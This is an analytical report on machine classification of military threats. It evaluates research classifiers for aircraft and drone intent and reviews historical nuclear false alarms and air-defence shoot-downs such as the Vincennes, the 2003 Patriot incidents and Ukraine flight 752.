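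The government in the decision theory examples considers a missed attack 20 times as bad as a mistaken response. If the penalty is 1 for a mistaken response and 0.1 for abstaining, the software should abstain whenever p is between 0.5 and 90 per cent. The penalty for abstaining rises as the deadline approaches, because waiting becomes more dangerous. When it reaches 0.5, the range shrinks to between 2.5 and 50 per cent. At 0.95, the range almost closes around 4.8 per cent, the probability at which this government would respond if it had to choose at once.

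A classifier with a fixed threshold for answering "unknown" will abstain too rarely early in an alarm or too often near the end. The threshold needs to change with the time left, and the software can adjust it properly only if its probabilities are realistic. If it reports 99.99 per cent when it should report 88 per cent, it will classify targets when it should abstain.

### From type to intent

The second half of the system labels each target hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. It combines the target's type with three signs of attack: the target is getting closer, its nose points towards the pilot's aircraft, and, if it is behind that aircraft, it is flying in roughly the same direction. The system got 93 per cent of the labels right.

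That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Bhutia and colleagues used the same three signs to decide which flight segments counted as attacks. The software was largely relearning its designers' rule. A plain decision tree that looked at each second separately also scored 93 per cent. Combining the seconds with Dempster's rule reduced the score to 85, because targets changed their behaviour mid-flight and the accumulated belief was slow to follow. The researchers brought the score back up to 93 by discarding earlier evidence whenever new evidence differed from it too sharply. Accumulating evidence makes more sense for an object's type, which stays the same throughout a flight, than for its intent, which can change from one second to the next.

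The system could also label an airliner "hostile" simply because it flies towards the pilot. When the system can't tell an airliner from a bomber, it classifies the target as "bomber or airliner". It places that class, like "unknown", in its medium threat level, and it defines a medium-level target that is making an attacking move as hostile. (The definition of "suspicious" covers the same case, so the labels overlap.) Designers of such software have to make the final threat label reflect any uncertainty about the target's type.

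The test also skips most of the problems earlier in the chain, because Bhutia and colleagues assume that all measurements arrive fused, synchronised and complete. They acknowledge that the system handles only one target at a time and does not model deception or cooperating targets.

### Drones with part of the flight missing

*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that deals mainly with missing data. The researchers simulated 990 drone flights near a building that needs protecting and used software to identify whether each drone was passing through (transit), observing (reconnaissance), testing a boundary without attacking (probe), attacking (strike) or leaving (escape). The flights came from 22 programs, each with its own pattern of movement. For every test, the researchers set aside one whole program per purpose, so they scored the software on movement patterns it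 had not been trained on.

Their own system, AeroMIR, is a small vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It receives up to 30 points from the radar track, a summary of the drone's behaviour (such as how directly it flew and whether it was approaching), one camera image and a definition of each purpose. It scores the five possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

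Chen and colleagues report Macro-F1, a score out of 100. For each of the five purposes, it combines the share of the software's claims that were right with the share of actual cases the software found, then averages the five results. The table compares AeroMIR with the best radar-only network.

| Share of radar history available | AeroMIR | Best radar-only network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44.4 | 47.3 |
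| 50% | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| 75% | 67.0 | 57.1 |
| 100% | 69.8 | 62.1 |

Most of the improvement comes between a quarter and three-quarters of the history. For AeroMIR, the last quarter adds less than 3 points, so a commander gains little by waiting for it. After only the first quarter, the software is wrong more often than it is right. These fractions are based on the number of radar points, which corresponds only roughly to time.

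The researchers also deleted one continuous stretch of radar data from each flight. With 40 per cent of the recording deleted, AeroMIR's score fell from 69.8 to 59.5 and the radar-only network's from 62.1 to 53.2. Both kept most of their accuracy, but the researchers chose the deleted stretches at random and left the camera images untouched. An opponent jamming a radar would choose the moment that hides the most, and smoke, cloud or darkness might affect the camera at the same time.

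Adding a second sensor did not always help. A conventional network scored 50.5 with radar and the camera image, while a similar network scored 55.4 with radar alone. AeroMIR gained almost 10 points from the image when it also had a behaviour summary, but less than 3 in a comparison without one. These comparisons used separately trained versions, so they show what a sensor adds at the design stage, but not how the software would perform if the camera failed during an alarm.

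Recognition rates varied widely by purpose. AeroMIR recognised 94 per cent of strikes but 24 per cent of probes, and the radar-only network recognised 3 per cent of probes. The distinction between a probe and a strike is probably the most important in the set, because an aircraft that tests a border and turns back calls for a very different response from one that attacks. If the software labels a probe as a strike, it reports an attack that is not happening.

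The results also varied with the choice of flight programs. Across three selections, AeroMIR's score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, not much smaller than its 7.8-point lead over the radar-only network. Chen and colleagues tested only on unfamiliar programs, which is the right way to test but does not show how much of the error is due to unfamiliarity. They also tested the underlying language model without training it on the task, but told it what each drone was carrying. It was right 20 per cent of the time, no better than picking one of the five answers at random. The model is small, and larger ones might do better.

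AeroMIR's scores rank the five answers, and Chen and colleagues say the scores do not measure risk. Nobody can treat a score for "strike" as a probability until the scores have been checked against outcomes in a set of flights that resembles real use.

### From test scores to real alarms

Both data sets are balanced. Bhutia and colleagues simulated as many missiles as airliners, and a fifth of the AeroIntent test flights are strikes. Chen and colleagues also gave every flight purpose the same mix of cargo, so a drone carrying a bomb is as likely to be passing through as attacking. This balance allows a fair comparison of programs, but the mix of traffic in real airspace is very different.

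Suppose that 1 track in 10,000 is hostile and that a detector with only two answers, "hostile" and "harmless", is right 93 per cent of the time on both kinds. By the same calculation as in the satellite example, only about 1 of its alarms in 750 is real. The share is so much lower here because the detector is so much weaker. (The figure illustrates what 93 per cent would mean. It is not a forecast for the system that Bhutia and colleagues built, which has three answers.)

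This detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,750 for half of its alarms to be real. To show such a rate with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need to run it on about 32,000 independent harmless tracks without a false alarm. Each AeroIntent test has 180 flights that are not strikes. A program that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.7 per cent. Bhutia and colleagues' roughly 16,000 test pieces come from only 800 flights, and pieces of the same flight tend to share errors.

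Recordings of ordinary air traffic could provide enough harmless tracks, since most airliners broadcast their position. They would also have exposed the unrealistic speeds. Hostile tracks are harder to obtain because the few recordings of real attacks are mostly secret and show the weapons of past wars. Real measurements can also be unrepresentative. Khawaja and colleagues describe a study that tried 15 classification methods on the radar reflections of six drones, measured in a chamber built to absorb stray echoes. They point out that outdoors, buildings block the radar's view, traffic adds moving clutter, and small drones are easy to confuse with birds. In AeroIntent, the simulator labels which radar returns come from the drone, so the software never has to find it.

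None of these tests includes an opponent who knows how the software works. A pilot could fly a strike along a transit route and turn only at the end, when three-quarters of the track already supports the wrong classification. Errors can also arise in situations no tester anticipated, as when the American Patriot system misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003. A test on simulated data can rule out software that fails even under easy conditions and show which of two programs handles a given data gap better. To estimate a false-alarm rate for actual use, developers would have to run the software silently on live data alongside an existing warning system for years and record every alarm it would have raised.

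## The record of false nuclear alarms

Nobody has published the results of a long silent trial on live warning data. The nearest substitute is the record of past alarms, in which officers had minutes to decide whether to believe a report of an attack. Six cases left enough evidence to examine. Declassified papers cover the three American cases, while evidence on the other three comes mostly from interviews, memoirs and government statements.

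| Case | Cause | How long the doubt lasted | How far up the alarm went |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, US radar in Greenland | Natural signal (the Moon) | Not recorded | NORAD and Strategic Air Command |
| November 1979, NORAD | Wrong data (a simulated attack) | Under 6 minutes, by the official account | Threat assessment conference |
| June 1980, NORAD | Equipment fault (a chip) | Minutes | Threat assessment conference, and probably the president's national security adviser |
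| September 1983, Soviet satellites | Natural signal (sunlight) | Minutes | The duty officer and, by some accounts, his superiors |
| January 1995, Norwegian research rocket | Real but harmless launch | Minutes | President Yeltsin, by his own account |
| March 2022, Indian missile | Real but unintended launch | Two days, until India explained | Pakistan's military command, at least |

### The Moon and the Sun

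The early warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it reported the Moon as a possible missile attack. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, records that the system predicted no impact points. NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.

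A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo takes 0.03 seconds to return from the edge of Thule's range, about 4,600 km away, and about 2.6 seconds from the Moon. The radar sends out many more pulses while the Moon's echo is returning. If it matches that echo to one of the later pulses, it places the Moon within missile range.

In October 1960, Thule had only scanning radars, which swept the sky in two fixed layers, and no tracking radar to follow the object. Ray explains in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Defense Command study of the radar network, that the original plans included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit postponed them. Builders were just starting on the site's first tracking radar that October and finished it in July 1961.

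Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar's signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Wainstein and colleagues mention neither claim. If the 99.9 per cent figure is genuine, it cannot have been a realistic probability of attack, since the system had not calculated where any missile would land.

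The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 also had a natural cause. Shortly after midnight, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported one missile coming from the United States, and later four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the reports false. Ground radars could not yet confirm or refute them because they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. Petrov was proved right only when no missiles arrived. Investigators later attributed the alarm to a rare alignment of the satellites' orbits with sunlight reflected from high clouds.

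The alarm came at a dangerous time. Earlier that month, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

Writers disagree about how close this false alarm came to causing a launch. Blair called it the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, and some accounts say that Soviet strategy required an immediate counter-attack on a warning like this. But Petrov could not order one. His superiors and the political leadership would have had to act on his report, and the radars would probably have had time to show that it was false. Accounts also differ on whether he told his superiors about the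 alarm at the time. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, distrusted the Americans so deeply that a confirmed warning might have made him want to strike first, though there is no way to test this.

A modern classifier could help most with natural signals, because sunlight and the Moon follow regular patterns and involve no deliberate deception. But it would still need enough examples, and after five days of operation the Thule radar had not recorded the Moon in every position. A model trained on its data could easily have made the same mistake. A simple rule based on an almanac would have worked from the first day, and the engineers fixed the problem with an improved filter. For the Soviet satellites, a classifier would have needed the Sun's angle, the cloud cover and at least a year of images from the same orbits. Soviet engineers instead began cross-checking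 with a satellite in a different orbit. This falls short of dual phenomenology, which requires two different types of sensor, but a reflection that dazzles one satellite is unlikely to dazzle another at a different angle.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack that was really a test scenario. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the warning satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. Some sensors sent their data straight to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command as well as to NORAD, so officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. The threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.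 By then NORAD had ordered fighters into the air, and the president's airborne command post also took off without him.

Other accounts contradict Brown on important points. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, though by Brown's timing the alarm was already over by then. Brown also said that no nuclear forces increased their alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes of a "full alert". Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he also had strong reason to reassure the president.

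During a test of NORAD's computers, output from software simulating an attack somehow reached the regular warning display. The familiar story that somebody loaded the wrong tape simplifies what happened, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

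A classifier could have done the most harm in this case. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that this warning, unlike earlier false ones, had the unmistakable signature of an all-out attack. Designers write test scenarios to resemble real attacks, so a classifier trained on simulated attacks could have labelled this scenario an attack with great confidence. To reject the warning, software would have needed a record of which sensor each report came from and a way to check the display against data that had not passed through NORAD's computer.

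### A 46-cent chip

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes what followed. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The Strategic Air Command display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

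Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the supposed launches followed no sensible sequence, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

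NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. This check caused the trouble when a chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Nobody at NORAD could see the errors because the command had no display of its outgoing messages.

Engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false warning of an attack. Some bomber crews started their engines again, though the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that officers did not call a threat assessment conference this time. Investigators blamed the chip. But in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

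The date of the best-known story about these alarms is uncertain. In his memoir, former defense secretary Robert Gates recounts that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

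The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) puts it in 1980, and Kimball specifies 3 June. June fits better, because UPI (2019) puts the 1979 alarm at 3 a.m. in Colorado, which is 5 a.m. in Washington, and because 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip turning zeros into 2s would produce. Gates also mentions exercise tapes, so he may have merged two events. If June is right, the president's adviser was preparing for nuclear war based on data that the command posts were already discarding.

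Catching this kind of fault does not require machine learning. NORAD added a standard error check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. It also changed the format of the test messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, in most circumstances, they should compare NORAD's figures with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Software that combines warning data could speed up that comparison, but only if it receives the raw and processed data separately.

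### Real objects that were not attacks

Some false alarms begin with a real object. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon called Odom at home and that he wondered how to spend his last four or five minutes.

On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training. Launches there were not unusual, but Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the "fan" of one track, the area where the missile might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Each new measurement narrows the fan, but the rest of the track was not yet available.

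The most famous false alarm from a harmless launch came on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists fired a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected a fast, multi-stage rocket climbing from a region where American submarines might operate. A single missile could begin a first strike by exploding high above Russia to blind the radars, although it makes little sense as the whole attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The doubt ended within minutes, when the track showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

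The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal that connects Russia's leaders to their commanders. Many writers take his statement as proof that Russia came within minutes of a launch decision. Sceptics reply that activating the briefcase only lets leaders confer, that Yeltsin had political reasons to dramatise the episode, and that no order to prepare a strike has come to light. The alarm probably reached Yeltsin, but we do not know whether he considered firing.

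India's accident of 9 March 2022 differs from the other cases because a real missile landed in another nuclear-armed country. The supersonic cruise missile carried no warhead and came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile, which was in the air for less than seven minutes and over Pakistan for less than four. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures. Unconfirmed press reports said Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong.

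A perfect classifier would have reported a missile in each of the three launches. Software could have checked the time, place and direction of the Soviet tests and the Norwegian rocket launch against a list of announced launches. In the Norwegian case, the list would have mattered more than any improvement in the radar. An attacker could announce a test as cover, so a match should lower the probability of an attack without ruling it out. The Indian launch was unannounced, and sensor data cannot show whether a launch was intentional, so Pakistan needed a phone call from India within a few minutes.

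### Petrov's reasons

Petrov later gave three main reasons for not believing the computer warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. And ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Software could use all three reasons, but only the last comes from sensor data.

Bayes' rule can account for the small number of missiles in an alarm. In the earlier example, the probability of an attack after one satellite alarm is 9 per cent. If 1 real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, and 9 false alarms in 10 would look that small, the probability drops to about 0.1 per cent. If 1 real attack in 5 would begin that way, it drops only to 2 per cent. No data set contains the true share of attacks that would begin so small, because it depends on what the enemy plans to do. An enemy who learned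 that the software dismissed small attacks could also begin with one, such as the single blinding explosion that worried the Russians in 1995.

Distrust can also be expressed as a probability. If there was a 1 per cent chance that the satellites had an undiagnosed fault, the same alarm implied a 4.7 per cent probability of attack. If the chance of a fault was 30 per cent, which is not absurd for a new system, the probability of attack was only 0.3 per cent. But somebody outside the program has to estimate the chance of a fault, because a classifier's test scores cover only situations its developers thought of, and false alarms often come from faults they did not anticipate. Petrov was an engineer and knew that people had already questioned this system's reliability.

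Of the reasons to doubt the alarm, the lack of radar confirmation is the easiest to automate, but it was probably the weakest at the time. Any missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon, so the lack of detections was not yet evidence of a false alarm. It became strong evidence later, once the radars should have detected any missiles, and software could track that change better than a tired officer.

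Petrov also spoke of a funny feeling in his gut. Perhaps he was only weighing the same reasons faster than he could put them into words. His recollection was published years later, when everyone knew the alarm was false, and people tend to remember good decisions as better reasoned than they were. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed Soviet leaders by several of the few minutes they had.

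### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people recognised the machines' bad data. Brown drew the same lesson from 1979. Good evidence supports this reading. In both cases, officers could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. Engineers had deliberately provided this second route, which exposed the error within minutes, and the warnings never reached the stage at which a president decides.

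GAO instead testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a reaction. The senators considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape a real attack and crews can shut the engines down again.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that a false warning could have had worse results during a serious crisis, or if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests. If the four missiles of March 1980 had flown on the night of 3 June, the sensors would have detected real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason for disbelieving the display.

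Sagan also argues that defence officials preferred to blame a chip or a single person's mistake, and so learned too little about how the organisation worked. The dates support him. In March 1980, NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. A different fault caused the next false alarms, in May and June. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, published in 1981, blamed poor management and inadequate computers for the system's wider shortcomings. Fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities eventually cost over $16 million. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring, and that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those of other commands. Officers who rely on comparing two displays may therefore see a contradiction caused by the computers.

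The two readings are compatible for the American cases. The safeguards worked, but it was also lucky that the alarms came in peacetime and that the errors left the raw sensor data intact. Luck probably played a larger role in 1983, because the outcome depended more on who was on duty. Petrov later suggested that colleagues with a purely military education might have reported an attack. We don't know what his superiors would have done with such a report, so several more safeguards may have stood between him and a launch.

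Six false alarms without a nuclear launch are too few to establish how likely such an alarm is to cause one. Even if each had carried a 10 per cent chance of a launch, there would have been a 53 per cent chance that none occurred.

### What the record leaves out

The record includes only alarms that someone disclosed. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from computer or communication faults, and its spokesmen could only tell Hart and Goldwater that there might be two or three a year. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until the National Security Archive published a memo about it in 2012. Most known cases are American because American law lets researchers request documents. The Soviet alarm became known through retired officers' recollections.

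The public record contains almost nothing from China, India or Pakistan. India's accidental missile launch in 2022 became public because the missile landed in Pakistan, whose government held a press conference. An accident or false alarm that stayed inside one of these countries would probably have remained secret, so the lack of reports doesn't show that they have a good safety record. An alarm between India and Pakistan, where missiles can arrive in minutes, might also end differently from the American ones.

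The greatest gap in the record is evidence about missed detections. The record can show that people rejected false warnings, but not that they would have accepted a true one. The closest evidence comes from test launches. According to Wainstein and colleagues, an American network of radio transmitters and receivers around the Soviet Union and China detected 198 of 210 Soviet intercontinental missile tests (94 per cent) in 1966 and 1967. It missed 12, although nobody was jamming it or trying to hide a surprise attack.

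Senators Hart and Goldwater raised the related question of whether the officers who handled the June alarms could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. After the officers had decided that the data were false, there was "an air of confusion" while they searched for the cause. An attacker who could feed false warnings into the system might do so to make a real attack harder to recognise. A classifier that had learned from a series of false alarms to distrust a sensor would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

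## Misidentified aircraft in the record of automated air defence

Nuclear warning crews have never had to recognise a real attack, but air defence crews have to in most wars, often in skies full of airliners and friendly aircraft. Their equipment has tracked targets automatically for decades, and they may have less than a minute to decide what a track is. Official investigators have examined three of their worst mistakes: the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries shot down two allied fighters during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

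The outcome of the first two cases depended partly on a system called "identification, friend or foe", or IFF. A radar site sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with its own code. Mode II codes are military, and Mode III codes are civil, though military aircraft can send them too. Mode IV is an encrypted exchange that only friendly forces should be able to complete. A correct Mode IV reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply may mean either that the aircraft is hostile or that its transponder is broken.

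### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner had taken off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, the US Navy's most advanced air defence system at the time, recorded everything it tracked. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with what the crew said and did.

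| Ship's time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | New track at 47 miles, sending a Mode III code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, climbing through 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | Announced an F-14 fighter after one operator read a Mode II code |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
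| 9:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report that it was descending |
| 9:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the Airbus 8 miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board. Captain William Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. His officers had told him that an F-14 was speeding up, descending towards the ship and ignoring every warning. At 385 knots, the Airbus would have reached the ship about a minute and a half later.

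The F-14 report came from a separate box that read IFF replies. The box received replies from one distance at a time, and the operator had to change that distance by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off and left the setting alone for almost 90 seconds, so the box was still set to Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, and the box probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to flight 655.

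The aircraft's altitude was also available on a small readout at each console, though the large screens in front of Rogers could not display it. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had a readout directly in front of him but didn't check it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who were calling out a descent.

Other information failed to reach the people who needed it. The Vincennes's warnings gave a course, speed and position but not the airliner's transponder code, so the pilot might not have known they were meant for him, and more than half went out on a military frequency. Cox (2018), who directed the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that a sailor checked the airline timetable and found no such flight, partly because the room was dark, the times were in different zones and the flight was late. Cox also writes that the captain of a nearby frigate,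 the Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals. But he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, with better radar, knew more, and he kept his judgement to himself.

### Good data, badly read

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He blamed stress and what his medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, at least one man unconsciously altered the readings to fit that belief. Four people supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

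The USS Vincennes's misidentification of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 was mainly an error in reading the system, though the design encouraged it. The IFF (identification friend or foe) box didn't follow the selected aircraft, which made the operator's mistake more likely. The screens didn't show altitude, so the captain had to rely on what the crew called out. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, recommended that the Navy look at correcting both faults. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that no one had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft.

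Investigators and historians disagree about a third possible cause, a change in the airliner's track number. Two ships had been tracking the airliner, and Aegis changed its number from 4474 to 4131 when it merged their reports. Cox writes that the computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so when Rogers asked about track 4474, he received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty recorded the change of number but found that the data link had not confused two tracks. Both can be right, since the link could have worked correctly while someone used the old number. The US Department of Defense timeline lends Cox some support. At 9:52 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the "F-14" flying at 445 or 450 knots, but Flight 655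 never exceeded about 385.

The reviewing officers also disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Crowe thought they did not, because without the F-14 report the label would have stayed "unknown, assumed enemy" and Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist has the better case, because Fogarty's own report calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. But Crowe's argument shows a weakness in the procedure. If "unknown" means "hostile unless proved otherwise", the crew cannot withhold judgement, and missing data count as evidence of an attack.

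The crew also had reasons to discount signs of an airliner. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes and followed airline routes. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A prior probability based on those challenges would put the chance of an airliner at about 1 per cent. A prior based on all traffic would be far higher, because ships usually recognised airliners and so challenged few of them. About 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day.

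Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air warfare officer, but the defense secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Crowe put the main blame on Iran for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. But Cox reports that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and that the Pentagon first kept this out of the published report. Cox also reports that Crowe later admitted he had been wrong to say the ship was in international waters.

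### Patriots over Iraq

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. The two incidents killed three airmen. In another incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar.

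The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, investigated both shoot-downs. Its full report is secret, and according to the published summary, investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes, so no public account of either shoot-down is as detailed as that of the Vincennes incident. The summary lists three main shortcomings.

Mode IV, the encrypted system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, "performed very poorly". The military had seen this in many training exercises and had not fixed it, which left the panel "puzzled". The panel had expected Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and radar aircraft to share and match their tracks, but the links and software to do this did not exist. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

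The last shortcoming was how people used the software. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust it. This suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to examine each target. In 2003 the system was set up as if most of what was in the sky were hostile, but nearly all of it was friendly. The batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

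SpaceNews fairly summarised the finding as "too much autonomy", but more human control helps only if the operator has evidence that didn't come through the same classifier. The failures of Mode IV and the data links had removed most of that evidence, so a person at the console would have had little to go on besides the software's label. The panel recommended more control for operators as well as working identification and data links.

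### A radar turned by 107 degrees

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran expected a counterstrike and had placed air defence units near the airport, but it had left the airspace open. One of these units, a mobile Tor-M1 launcher with its own radar, shot the airliner down and killed all 176 people on board.

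According to Iran, the crew moved the launcher about 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and failed to realign it with north. The radar still measured distances correctly and showed how targets moved relative to one another, but every compass direction it gave was wrong. Iranian investigators put the error at 107 degrees in their *Factual Report* of July 2020 and at 105 degrees in their final report. The launcher stayed on standby until 6:07. FlightGlobal reports that the delayed airliner began its take-off about four minutes later.

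At 6:13:56 the operator saw a target to the west-southwest, at a bearing of 250 degrees, flying on a course of 52 degrees. Subtracting the 107-degree misalignment from each gives a real bearing of 143 degrees, to the southeast, where the airport was, and a real course of 305 degrees, close to the direction of the runway. The target was an ordinary departure, but the misalignment made it appear to be approaching from the direction of Iraq.

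The missile operator tried to report the aircraft to the air defence coordination centre, which had cleared the flight for take-off. According to Janes (2020), recordings indicate that the message never reached the centre, which might otherwise have noticed that his unit was misaligned. At 6:14:41, 45 seconds after the first sighting, he had received no answer, and he fired anyway. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* notes that this was against procedure. The airliner had a working transponder and had done nothing unusual.

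The fault in this case was in the radar's reference direction, which someone should have checked before switching the radar on. The tracking worked, and the operator accurately read what the display showed, so the case doesn't fit neatly into software errors or reading errors. As far as anyone outside Iran can tell, the operator then classified the object himself. Displays of this type usually show an unidentified object as a plain symbol, and Iran has not explained how he decided that this one was a threat.

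The inquiries blamed different people. Iran's investigators described a chain of four errors in alignment, communication, identification and following procedure, all at or near the operator's level. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the operator probably misaligned the radar and mistook the airliner for a threat, and found no evidence that anyone authorised him to fire. But it mainly blames senior officials who put units on high alert beside an international airport without closing the airspace or warning airlines. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the coordination centre had civil radar data on the flight, and that Iran has never shown whether anyone passed the data to the missile unit.

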